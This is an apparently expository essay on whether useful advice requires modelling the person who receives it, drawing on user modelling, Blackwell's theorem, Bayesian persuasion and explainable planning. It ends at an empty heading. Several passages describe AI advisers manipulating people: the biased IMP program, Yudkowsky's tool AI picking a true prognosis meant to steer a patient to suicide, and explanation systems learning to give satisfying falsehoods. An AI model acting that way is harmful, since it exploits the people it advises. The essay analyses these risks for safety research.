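# Whether useful advice requires modelling the person who receives it

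## What it means for an adviser to model a person

An adviser models a person when it uses its beliefs about what that person knows, wants or feels to decide what to say. Doctors, lawyers and teachers do this routinely. Programmers have tried to build the skill into computer systems since the late 1970s, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some of it without being told to. The skill matters in AI safety because some researchers want AI systems that only advise people and never act for them, reasoning that an adviser can do less damage than an agent. An adviser that understands a person well may be more useful to them, but it may also be better able to manipulate them.

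### Four things to know about a patient

A preference-sensitive decision has several defensible options, and the best one depends on what the person values. For example, a doctor might offer a patient a choice between surgery and medication. Surgery would probably end her symptoms permanently, but it carries a small risk of a serious complication and would keep her off work for some weeks. Medication would control her symptoms for as long as she takes it, with side effects that some people hardly notice and others find hard to bear.

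An adviser, human or machine, could know four kinds of thing about a patient considering an operation. The first is her situation. She is 61, takes a blood thinner, lives alone and teaches the violin for a living. The second is what she values. For instance, she would accept some risk to stop taking daily tablets. The third is what she already believes, some of it wrong. She thinks the operation still leaves a long scar like her father's, but her surgeon would work through small cuts. The fourth is how she reacts to wording, tone and pressure. A death rate frightens her but the equivalent survival rate does not, and she tends to agree with whoever last spoke firmly.

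An analysis can take account of the facts of a patient's situation without a view of her mind. If she takes a blood thinner, for example, her risk of bleeding during surgery changes, and an analysis that left this out would be wrong about her case. The analysis can still be impersonal, meaning that it reports the options and their likely results with the same content whether the reader is the patient, her daughter or her surgeon.

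The dispute concerns her values, her beliefs and her reactions. An adviser that uses these can tailor its advice, changing the content, emphasis or manner to fit one person (many studies call this personalization). An adviser can learn some of these things by asking, but has to infer others. The patient can state her values if somebody asks. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, an early account of advisory programs, note that a program which recommends books can ask its users directly about their tastes. They contrast this with underlying biases, which a system has to infer from what the person says because asking outright would give offence.

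False beliefs pose another difficulty because the person who holds one does not know it is false and so cannot report it as a mistake. Kass and Finin describe a traveller at a station who says she has a plane to catch at 5:15 and asks for the next train to the airport. If no train will get there in time, a departure time alone would answer her question but not help her catch the plane. A cooperative attendant would notice that she believes the train will get her there in time, warn her that it won't, and perhaps suggest another way to go.

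People worry most about an adviser's knowledge of how they will react, and programmers were already using such knowledge in the 1980s. Kass and Finin discuss IMP, a program that answered questions from someone considering an apartment. Its operator could set it to favour the apartment, oppose it, or stay neutral. When set in favour, it volunteered flattering details and softened the drawbacks with qualifiers. Before answering, it also simulated how a proposed answer would change the user's opinion of the apartment. Kass and Finin describe the program as cooperative and biased "while appearing to be objective". This method doesn't require false statements, because a program can bias its answers by choosing which true details to add and where to put them.

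### User models and population models

A user model is the information an adviser holds or infers about one particular person. A population model is knowledge of how people in general read, make decisions and make mistakes, and an adviser can use it without knowing anything about the individual. A hospital uses a population model if it prints the survival rate and the death rate side by side because many readers react too strongly to either figure alone. A station attendant uses one when a traveller asks, "Can you tell me what time the next train to the airport departs?" The attendant knows from experience with other travellers that this one would be surprised to hear only "yes".

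The distinction is old in computing. In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) contrasted a model of a "canonical", or typical, user with models of individual users, and argued that designing for the typical user often serves nobody especially well. Studies of text editors had found that experts wanted as few keystrokes as possible, while beginners did better with whole English words as commands. But individual models are harder to build. Designers can define a typical user once and build that model into the program. A system with many different users has to construct its models during use, and most of their contents will be guesses, so it must also store a confidence level for each guess and revise guesses that conflict. A common compromise was the stereotype, a predefined set of assumptions about a class of people. The program applies the set when a few facts about a user match it, then replaces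 individual assumptions as it gathers more information.

Models also differ in when they are built and who builds them. Designers can study readers before they print a leaflet, or a system can build its model during the conversation. Designers build most population models beforehand, and most user models come from conversation, though a questionnaire that a patient fills in at home gives her doctor a user model before they speak. Conversely, Kass and Finin mention that a program could refine its general model slightly with each person it serves, until the model described the average user. Timing matters for oversight because anybody can test a leaflet before the first patient reads it, whereas a model built during a conversation does not exist until the person is already talking to the adviser.

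A language model already includes this second modeller. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models infer attributes of their users from ordinary conversation and adapt their answers accordingly, even when the users never state those attributes. A programmer in 1983 who wanted no user model could leave it out, but a designer who wants the same from an adviser built on a language model today has to find a way to remove the user model or stop it from affecting the advice.

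### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants and feels, and to use that to predict or influence their behaviour. A user model is a body of content that this ability might produce. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) places beliefs about the beliefs of others at the core of theory of mind, and observes that it serves both cooperation and manipulation. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) gives a similar definition and warns that as the ability improves, a system might draw private information out of harmless-looking conversation, deceive users more precisely, or win trust it has not earned.

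Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but most children under four say the box. To answer correctly, a child has to separate what Sally believes from what the child knows to be true. A doctor makes the same inference when they realise that a patient does not know surgeons now work through small cuts.

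Leading language models now routinely pass the classic versions, but this does not show skill in conversation, partly because the stories are famous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the stories circulate widely on the internet with their answers, and so are probably in most training data. New stories avoid this problem, and small changes to old ones can be revealing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that a person who saw only the label would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Later models handle such changes better.

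Passing a theory-of-mind test also doesn't show what kind of process produced the answer. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside a mid-sized model and found components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. These components are not specific to mental states, although the researchers leave open the possibility that the model also does some computation specific to beliefs. This may matter less for an adviser than it seems to, because a general mismatch detector could still pick out a patient's outdated idea of an operation.

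What matters more for advice is the step from a prediction to a suitable reply. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, note that the reader of a story often has facts about the characters and their world that a partner in conversation lacks. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate literal theory of mind, which is predicting what somebody will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. They measure the functional kind by regret:

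$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The largest basic version of Llama 2 predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it averaged 0.97 points per round less than the best possible reply would have earned, about the same shortfall as choosing at random. A simple learning program that kept a table of past moves fell short by only 0.08 points. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the experiment shows that a model can predict a partner's moves accurately and still fail to respond well to them.

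In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques that raise models' scores on story-based tests of theory of mind. They applied the techniques to GPT-4o and a small Llama model in simulated conversations, and found no reliable gain when the user wanted a maths answer, an edited document or working code. GPT-4o improved modestly in counselling conversations, but a study with 100 participants suggested that people often could not tell the difference.

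### Uptake, decision quality and manipulation

Suppose the patient was leaning toward tablets, the adviser recommended surgery, and she booked the operation. Uptake, which is how far a person's decision moves toward the advice, was high. Decision quality is how well the decision serves the person's own aims, whether or not it follows the advice. If she would mind the weeks without teaching more than she would ever mind the tablets, booking the operation made her decision worse. Researchers can measure uptake by asking for her choice before and after the advice, but to measure decision quality they also have to find out her aims. Otherwise they can't tell whether an adviser is good or only persuasive.

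Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning instead of giving reasons the person could endorse. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) follows philosophers who also require the influence to be hidden. Under the definition used here, an adviser who knows that the patient yields to a firm voice, and uses one for that reason, manipulates her. This holds even if every sentence is true and surgery really does suit her best, so that uptake and decision quality both rise. An adviser who instead tells her about the small cuts gives her a reason that she can check and would want to have, but this adviser also had to know or guess something about her mind. Using a user model is therefore not manipulation in itself, though the model can be used to manipulate.

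### Would an AI that only advises still need the dangerous skill?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, urged AI safety researchers to take "tool AI" more seriously. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which works out a route, displays it, and leaves the user to decide whether to follow it. More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probabilities of answers to questions and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes keeping the effects of a predictor's answers out of its training. But if such an adviser must understand its readers to help them, the design may bring back the capability that makes AI dangerous to its users.

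The argument that useful advice does not require modelling the person who receives it starts from the claim that advice is useful when it is right about the options and clear about their consequences. The patient can judge for herself which option suits her, since she knows better than any adviser what she minds and what she can live with, and she can ask when something puzzles her. Designers can make the account clear in advance using what they know about readers in general. A tool that only displays information also gains nothing when she misunderstands it. As Karnofsky writes of Google Maps, "it has no reason to try to 'trick' me".

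Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, gave the opposing case the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A chess computer's full explanation for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no human can use. Something has to select the few facts worth showing, and the right selection depends on what the listener already believes and will make of them. Formally, the program models the user, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and picks the explanation that gives the closest match. If it aims instead for a good outcome as it defines one, a falsehood that steers the user there will score well. Requiring the program to tell the truth would not fully prevent harm. In an example Yudkowsky borrows, somebody asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program selects a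 true but hopeless prognosis because it predicts that the patient will respond by ending their life.

A system may not need to model the reader if it can choose its explanations on some basis other than their predicted effect on that reader. For example, it could use a fixed format that designers have tested on many people. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when no such format works because the plan is too complicated to show in full and different readers need different parts of it.

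## When the same report serves everyone

A theorem in statistics supports the idea of one report for every reader. In the early 1950s David Blackwell, a mathematician at Howard University, showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone, whatever their prior beliefs and goals, exactly when the second is a noisy version of the first. An adviser that hands over all its evidence therefore serves the reader at least as well as one that selects evidence for her, provided she can make full use of it.

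### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a scan for a disease has three possible results. If the patient has the disease, the result is "suspicious" 60% of the time, "unclear" 30% and "clear" 10%. If she is healthy, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. The clinic's letters use only the words "suspicious" and "clear", so a clerk passes on those results unchanged and tosses a coin to choose the word for each unclear one. A patient with the disease then gets the word "suspicious" 75% of the time, and a healthy patient gets it 25% of the time. Statisticians call the letter a garbling of the scan, because anyone with the scan result could produce the letter without knowing anything else about the patient.

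The figures come from QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture that writes the two sources as matrices:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}}_{\mu\ \text{(scan)}}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q\ \text{(clerk)}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}}_{\nu\ \text{(letter)}}$$

Each row of μ and ν is a state of the world (diseased or healthy), and each column is a possible message. Each row of Q gives the chances of the two words for one scan result. Now take a person with prior beliefs p about the state s, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in that state. If she picks the best action after each message x, the source μ is worth

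$$V_{p,u}(\mu)=\sum_x \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,\mu(x\mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

Blackwell's theorem is then

$$\nu=\mu Q\ \text{for some } Q\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad V_{p,u}(\mu)\ge V_{p,u}(\nu)\ \text{for every } p \text{ and every } u$$

The survey *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a third equivalent condition, that any strategy a person could carry out with ν she could also carry out with μ. This makes one direction of the theorem easy to see. A patient with the scan result could toss the coin herself and then do whatever she would have done with the letter, so having the scan result can't leave her worse off. The harder direction is that if no clerk could turn μ into ν, somebody, with some beliefs and some values, would do better with ν. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proves the easy direction, but proves the hard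 one only for two states. The statisticians Sherman and Stein extended the result to any source with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction too.

The words "for every p and every u" matter because a garbling may leave one person no worse off and another much worse off. Suppose each patient has a 50% chance of having the disease. One patient thinks that treating a healthy person and missing the disease are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. Her expected loss is 0.25 with either the scan result or the letter. Another thinks missing the disease is three times as bad. Her expected loss is 0.35 with the scan result and 0.50 with the letter, because she would want treatment after every unclear result and can't tell from the letter which results were unclear. To send short letters without harming anyone, a clinic would have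 to find out how each patient weighs the two errors, which it doesn't need to know if it sends everyone the full result.

The same reasoning covers tailored advice. An adviser's message to a particular patient depends on its evidence, including facts about her situation such as the blood thinner, and on what it knows about her beliefs and values. If she has all the evidence and knows her own beliefs and values at least as well as the adviser does, she could in principle write the message herself. The message is then a garbling of what she already has, so it can't improve her decision.

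The argument assumes that the reader can read everything without effort, understand it correctly, and apply her own values to it. The theorem's decision-maker does all of this perfectly, and also updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Real readers don't do this perfectly, so a longer report can be worse for them than a short one.

The theorem also doesn't help much with a choice between two short reports. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, notes that requiring one source to be better than another for everyone is a strong condition and that most pairs of sources fail it. One leaflet might explain the operation in detail and another the tablets, and different patients would prefer different leaflets. The clinic can avoid the choice by handing out both, since both together are at least as good as either one alone. It needs to know something about the patient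 only if she will read just one.

### Surgery or medication

Suppose surgery gives an 80% chance of recovery and a 4% risk of serious harm, while medication gives a 65% chance of recovery and no such risk. If recovery has a value of 1 and the harm has a value of −L, where L depends on the patient, then surgery is worth 0.80 − 0.04L and medication is worth 0.65. Surgery is therefore better when L is below 3.75. Suppose also that L is 1 for half the patients, for whom the harm would be as bad as recovery would be good, and 10 for the other half.

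| Advice | Patients with L = 1 | Patients with L = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for all | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Medication for all | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A recommendation fitted to each patient | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.705 |
| A table stating the threshold, read correctly | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.705 |

An adviser that must recommend the same treatment to everyone should choose medication. If it knows each patient's L, it can do better by 0.055 on average, equivalent to five or six extra recoveries per hundred patients. But a printed table achieves the same result without the adviser learning L, because each patient supplies her own. The table lists the chances of recovery and harm for each treatment, with a note that surgery is better for anyone who thinks the harm is less than 3.75 times as bad as recovery is good.

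The table loses its advantage if enough people misuse it. A patient with L = 1 who wrongly chooses medication over surgery loses 0.11, while a patient with L = 10 who makes the opposite mistake loses 0.25. If both groups err equally often, the average loss per error is 0.18, and the table does better than recommending medication to everyone until about 31% of readers choose wrongly (0.055 ÷ 0.18). Whether real readers stay below that rate would have to be tested.

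The effect of mistakes also depends on who makes them. If only patients with L = 10 make mistakes, the table does worse than medication for all once 44% of them do, which is 22% of all readers. If only patients with L = 1 make mistakes, the table can never do worse than medication for all, because at worst everyone takes medication.

A fitted recommendation can also be wrong, because the adviser might guess L incorrectly from a patient's age and occupation. If it does so for 20% of each group, and the patients follow its advice, the average falls to 0.669. At 31%, fitted advice is also no better than recommending medication to everyone. So a user model helps here only if the adviser makes fewer mistakes about a patient's values than she makes with the table. An adviser that asks her is more likely to do so than one that guesses.

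### Readers with limited attention

Now suppose that 20 facts bear on the decision, the patient doesn't know 3 of them, and she will read only 3 of the 20. If she picks at random, she will learn 0.45 new facts on average (3 × 3/20), and about 60% of the time she will learn none. An adviser that knows which facts she lacks can give her all 3, though methods for learning this vary in reliability.

A model of the population may capture part of the benefit of modelling each reader. Suppose surveys show that three particular facts are each unknown to 60% of patients. A leaflet that opens with those three will give patients who read that far an average of 1.8 facts they didn't know, without using information about any individual patient. If all 20 facts are equally likely to be unknown, opening with those three does no better than opening with three picked at random.

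People don't read at random, of course. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, treats attention as something people spend where they expect it to pay. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, sum up its starting point as "Available information is not internalized information." In the standard version a person chooses how closely her action y will follow the state of the world x, so as to maximise

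$$\mathbb{E}[U(y,x)]-\lambda\, I(y;x)$$

Here U is her payoff, I is mutual information, which measures how much she expects her uncertainty to fall, and λ is the effort each unit of information takes, measured in the same units as U. People in this model are more attentive when the stakes are higher and when they are more unsure, and they make mistakes where being careful would take more effort than it is worth.

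A simple case shows how strongly prior beliefs matter. Suppose exactly one of two treatments is right for the patient, that choosing it is worth 1, and that λ is 1 (with natural logarithms in the formula for I). She will then read just enough to become about 73% sure one way or the other:

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}}\approx 0.73$$

A patient who is already sure enough of her choice won't read the leaflet. She may be 80% sure that medication is right for her, partly because she expects surgery to leave a long scar. Even if the leaflet accurately explains that surgery needs only small cuts, it won't affect her decision because she won't open it.

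The theory thus implies that, in the 20-facts example, a reader who knows where her gaps are will do better than 0.45, because she will go straight to the topics she is unsure about. But if she confidently holds three false beliefs, she will focus on other topics and may correct none of those beliefs. An adviser who knew about them could put the one fact that matters in the first line.

Plainer writing is also a remedy, and it requires no user model. If it halves the attention that reading requires, the 73% figure rises to 88%, and the patient who was 80% sure now reads. Doubling the stakes would have the same effect, but a clinic can't usually do that.

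Besides choosing what to put first, a well-meaning adviser can sometimes help by withholding information, as Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention Management*. In their model, the adviser cares only about how good the reader's decision is, while the reader also minds the effort of reading. Full information is always best when there is a single issue to settle, but when there are several, leaving something out can lead the reader to pay attention to the rest.

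The same economists work through an example in *Optimal Attention Management* (2020). A student faces exam statements that are true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). He answers each with a number between −1 and 1, and loses marks according to the square of his distance from the right answer. In the model it takes as much effort to tell true from uncertain as to tell true from false, but the first distinction moves his answer by only 1 and the second by 2. He will keep two messages apart only if

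$$|a'-a|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert v'-v\rVert$$

where a and a′ are the answers he would give after the two messages, v and v′ are the beliefs behind them, and κ is his cost of attention. For true and uncertain, the answers are 1 apart and the beliefs √2 apart, so he will attend to everything only while κ is at most one half.

When attention takes more effort than that, the teacher can help by not reporting exactly what she knows. If the effort is still fairly low, she should present some true and false statements as uncertain. If it is higher, she should present uncertain statements as leaning one way. The student knows her policy, so she isn't deceiving him. But the best policy depends on his prior beliefs and on how much effort attention takes him, and a teacher who misjudges that effort may exaggerate when she ought to downplay. This supports modelling the reader, but the argument is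 delicate and comes from a stylised model with no data on real students.

Advisers with other aims can exploit limited attention too. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes work by Alex Bloedel and Ilya Segal on a retailer whose choice of product details influences what shoppers notice and therefore what they buy. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) study a platform that wants to keep the attention of a user who can process only limited information and may leave at any time. Its best strategy is to send rare but highly informative signals. Until one arrives, the user is as uncertain as at the start, and so has a reason to stay.

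### Persuasion with true findings

An adviser who controls what evidence is produced can steer even a reader with unlimited attention and flawless reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants just verdicts, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but by law must report the results in full.

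With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. With a complete one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. That is 60% of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and half of them are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts them all, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way. She can't do better by ignoring him, because her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, whereas a complete investigation would have made them all right.

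Neither party has said anything false, and the judge has reasoned correctly. So by the definition used here, the prosecutor has not manipulated her, although the economists write of manipulating her action. His investigation is a garbling of the complete investigation, so by Blackwell's theorem she should always prefer the complete one if she can get it. Often she can't, because nobody has gathered the missing evidence.

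The model makes the strong assumption that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that relaxing this assumption never lets a sender gain more from communicating, so 60% is an upper limit.

To get the most convictions, the prosecutor needs to know the judge's prior beliefs and how sure she must be before she convicts. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 60% likely, an investigation designed for a 50% threshold gets him no convictions, and he would have done better to investigate completely. The opposite mistake hurts him less, because if he designs for 60% and the threshold is 50%, she still convicts half the defendants. Robertson finds a similar asymmetry when the judge is loss-averse, meaning that she gives losses more weight than equal gains. A prosecutor who underestimates her loss aversion can't persuade her.

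He doesn't need perfect knowledge, though. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) considers a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs only to within small intervals and plans for the worst case or tries to limit regret. In the courtroom example, such caution lowers the conviction rate only slightly. If the prosecutor knows only that the threshold lies between 50% and 52%, he can design for 52% and still win convictions in about 58% of cases.

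A prosecutor can also do some steering with only a population model. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their method to receivers whose preferences the sender doesn't know, by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose half of all judges convict at a 50% probability of guilt and half at 80%. A prosecutor who knows only this should design for the 80% judges, and will win convictions in 37.5% of cases. If he knows which kind of judge he faces, he can win 60% of cases with the 50% judges and 37.5% with the 80% judges, or about 49% on average. Complete investigations would give him 30% with either kind. In this example he gains 7.5 percentage points from knowing the mix of judges, and about 11 more from knowing the judge in front of him.

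In the surgery example, an adviser could use knowledge of each person's values, but a table that was the same for everyone did just as well. The prosecutor, by contrast, wins fewer convictions with a single investigation for all judges than with a separate one for each. If he had wanted the verdicts to be just instead, a complete investigation would have been his best choice with every judge. So when readers are ideal, an adviser that shares the reader's aims gains nothing from knowing about her individually, while an adviser with different aims can gain a lot.

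### Which knowledge repairs which premise

An honest adviser has reason to model readers because they fall short of the ideal. When readers have limited attention, it is useful to know what they already believe. In the 20-facts example, knowing this raises the number of gaps filled from 0.45 to 3. Surveys of other patients can supply part of this knowledge.

To reduce misreading, designers need to know how people read, and they can learn much of this by testing a report on a sample of readers. Suppose 40% of patients choose wrongly with the first draft of the treatment table. The table's average value is then 0.633, which is worse than putting everyone on medication. If a redesign halves the error rate, the value rises to 0.669 and the table is worth printing. The designers need to model individual readers only to the extent that people misread the same table in different ways.

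Some patients understand the table but can't apply their values to it. For them, somebody has to know L, or at least whether it is above 3.75, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. A calculator on the clinic's website could ask the patient how bad the harm would be for her and do the arithmetic without sharing her answer with anyone. The program would be the same for every visitor. This works less well for a patient who has no settled view of the harm, because the way the question is presented may influence her answer.

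An adviser has less need to know how a particular patient reacts to wording and pressure. If a death rate frightens her into misjudging a risk, printing the survival rate beside it can help her without a user model. If she tends to agree with whoever last spoke firmly, an adviser could use that to make her more likely to follow the advice, but not to improve what she reads, how well she understands it or how she weighs it against her own values.

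## Finding out what a person already believes

An adviser can put the most useful fact first only if it can tell which of the reader's beliefs are misleading her. Model reconciliation computes this, and explains a plan by correcting only the beliefs that make the plan look wrong to the person. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for robots that have to justify their plans to people. Earlier programs had mostly justified a plan from their own knowledge alone. The researchers call this a "soliloquy", because it helps only a listener who already shares that knowledge.

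One example is a robot that must tuck in its arm before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this will think that step of the robot's plan is pointless, and might topple the robot by leaving it out. Telling them that the arm must be tucked first is enough to make the plan look sensible.

### A closed bridge

The same steps work for choosing a route. A patient is driving to the hospital, and her navigation program recommends the tunnel. The program has its own map and an estimate of the map in her head.

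| Route | Program's map | Driver's map, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | closed | 10 minutes |
| Tunnel | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Harbour road | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The maps show the same travel time for the harbour road only by coincidence. A new bypass has cut ten minutes from that route and roadworks have added ten, and she hasn't heard of either. So the maps differ on the bridge, the tunnel time, the bypass and the roadworks.

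The tunnel is the best route on the program's map but not on hers. To find an explanation, the program starts from her map and tries the corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on, working out the best route each time. Correcting just the tunnel time, just the bypass or just the roadworks leaves the bridge as the best route, at 10 minutes. When the program marks the bridge as closed, the tunnel becomes the best route on her map too, and the search stops.

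An explanation is complete if the plan is the best one in the person's model once she accepts the corrections:

$$C(\pi,\widehat{M})=C^{*}_{\widehat{M}}$$

Here π is the plan, M̂ is her corrected model, C(π, M̂) is the number of minutes the plan takes in that model, and C* is the fewest minutes any plan takes in it. "The bridge is closed" is a minimally complete explanation, meaning the shortest one that is complete.

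The explanation leaves her other three beliefs uncorrected, so if a friend later tells her about the bypass, she will think the harbour road takes 15 minutes, and the tunnel will look like bad advice again. An explanation is monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here is that the bridge is closed and there are roadworks on the harbour road. To find it, the program works backwards from its own map, looking for the largest set of differences it can safely leave uncorrected.

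Two simpler rules need no search. The program could list all four differences, which is complete but longer, or only those that concern the recommended route. Under the second rule, it would tell her that the tunnel takes 18 minutes, not 20, and leave her wondering why she shouldn't take the bridge.

The search slows down as the number of differences grows. Twenty differences can be combined in more than a million ways, and the program may have to solve a new planning problem for each combination it tries. Chakraborti and colleagues speed up the search by first trying corrections that affect a step in either the recommended plan or the one the person expects.

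The user model only shortens the explanation. A program without a model of the driver's beliefs could show her its whole map, and she would find the tunnel herself. In their survey of the field, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) likewise describe the model of the person as a filter for deciding which information is new and relevant to her. So the method is most useful when the system has a lot of information, the person has little attention to spare, and only a few of her mistakes matter.

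It also assumes that she can work out the best plan from a given model as well as the system can. That is reasonable for three routes, but not for Yudkowsky's chess computer. The player and the computer know the same rules and see the same board, so there is nothing to correct, and the shortest complete explanation is empty. The player lacks the computer's calculation. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, suggest partial remedies, such as simplifying the problem or comparing the plan with one alternative, but they think that accurate models of the limits of human reasoning are still far off.

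### Tests with people

In a 2018 follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated search of a damaged building. A robot inside has an up-to-date map, but its human commander outside has only the original and doesn't know where rubble has blocked a corridor or a wall has collapsed.

In the first study, 22 people took the robot's place. They saw both maps side by side and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that each of 12 routes was the best available. Twelve had no further instructions, and they mostly marked every difference. The researchers asked the other ten to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently work out which of a listener's mistakes matter, but many list every difference when they have no reason to be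 brief. That takes only a comparison of the two maps, and the lists in this study were short. The study doesn't show how well people infer a listener's beliefs, because the participants could see the commander's map.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best available or merely workable. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. The robot gave either a minimally complete explanation, a full list of differences, or a list of the differences that concerned the recommended route. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most participants said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

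This is weaker evidence than it seems. Whenever the explanation was minimally complete or a full list, the right answer was "best available", so somebody who just trusted the robot would have scored well. The third kind of explanation provides stronger evidence, because on several maps it proved only that the route was workable, and participants still tended to answer correctly. But the researchers draw no conclusion about whether minimal explanations worked better than full lists. If minimal explanations don't work better, there is little reason to build a user model to compute them.

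A robot can also avoid explaining itself by choosing the route that the commander expects. It uses the same user model, but adapts its plan to the commander's mistakes instead of correcting them. In the study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 in the planner's units and took about 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these routes about a third of the time.

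### When the model is missing or wrong

The researchers drew both maps themselves, so the robot's model of the commander was guaranteed to be right. A navigation program has to guess what the driver knows. If it wrongly assumes that she has heard about the bridge, it will calculate that the tunnel already looks best to her and offer no explanation, and she will set off for the bridge. If it wrongly assumes that she hasn't heard, it will only tell her something she already knew.

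A program that is unsure can choose an explanation that works for several possible drivers. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation E as the total probability of the models in which it succeeds:

$$R(E)=\sum_{i\,:\,\pi\text{ is best in }M_i\text{ after }E}P(M_i)$$

If there is a 30% chance that the driver knows about the bypass, "the bridge is closed" has a robustness of 0.7, because a driver who knows about the bypass but not the roadworks would switch to the harbour road. Mentioning the roadworks as well raises the robustness to 1. The researchers call an explanation with a robustness of 1 conformant.

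In the paper's example, a robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs. That gives 16 possible models, and three corrections are enough whichever one the commander holds. The robot only has to test its plan in two extreme models, one where the uncertain facts make the goal as easy as possible to reach and one where they make it as hard as possible. If the plan is the best one in the easy model and still works in the hard one, it is the best in every model between them, because no other plan can do better there than in the easy model.

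Sreedharan and colleagues use the same method to explain one plan to several people at once, which brings it close to impersonal analysis. If the possible models cover all the drivers in a city, the program's explanation could go on a road sign reading "Bridge closed. Roadworks on harbour road." The sign's designers need a model of the city's drivers as a group, but not of each person who reads it.

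Instead of hedging, the program can ask the driver whether she has heard about the bypass, and leave out the roadworks if she says no. Asking lowers the average number of corrections from 2 to 1.3, so the question is worth asking only if answering it takes her less effort than absorbing 0.7 of a correction. Asking also raises an ethical problem, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, because a program that asks questions in order to say less is taking advantage of what the person doesn't know. They accept that this could count as lying by omission.

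Other versions of the method start with even less information about the person. A program can assume that she knows nothing, or that she has a simplified version of its own model. It can also learn from a group of similar people which messages make each step of a plan look sensible to them, which is again a population model. Chakraborti and colleagues warn in their survey that a system trained this way may produce whatever explanations people find satisfying, true or not. The version in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* draws every message from the system's own model, which prevents deliberate falsehoods, but the system could still learn to favour the most reassuring truths.

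The system's model may be wrong, rather than the person's. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a program that helps a commander plan how to fight fires. In their example, RADAR's explanation was that the commander must alert the fire chief before sending out large engines or rescuers. The commander accepted this for rescuers but rejected it for engines, and the program made a new plan accordingly. A person who can reject each correction separately is harder to mislead by accident, at least about matters she knows well.

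### False corrections

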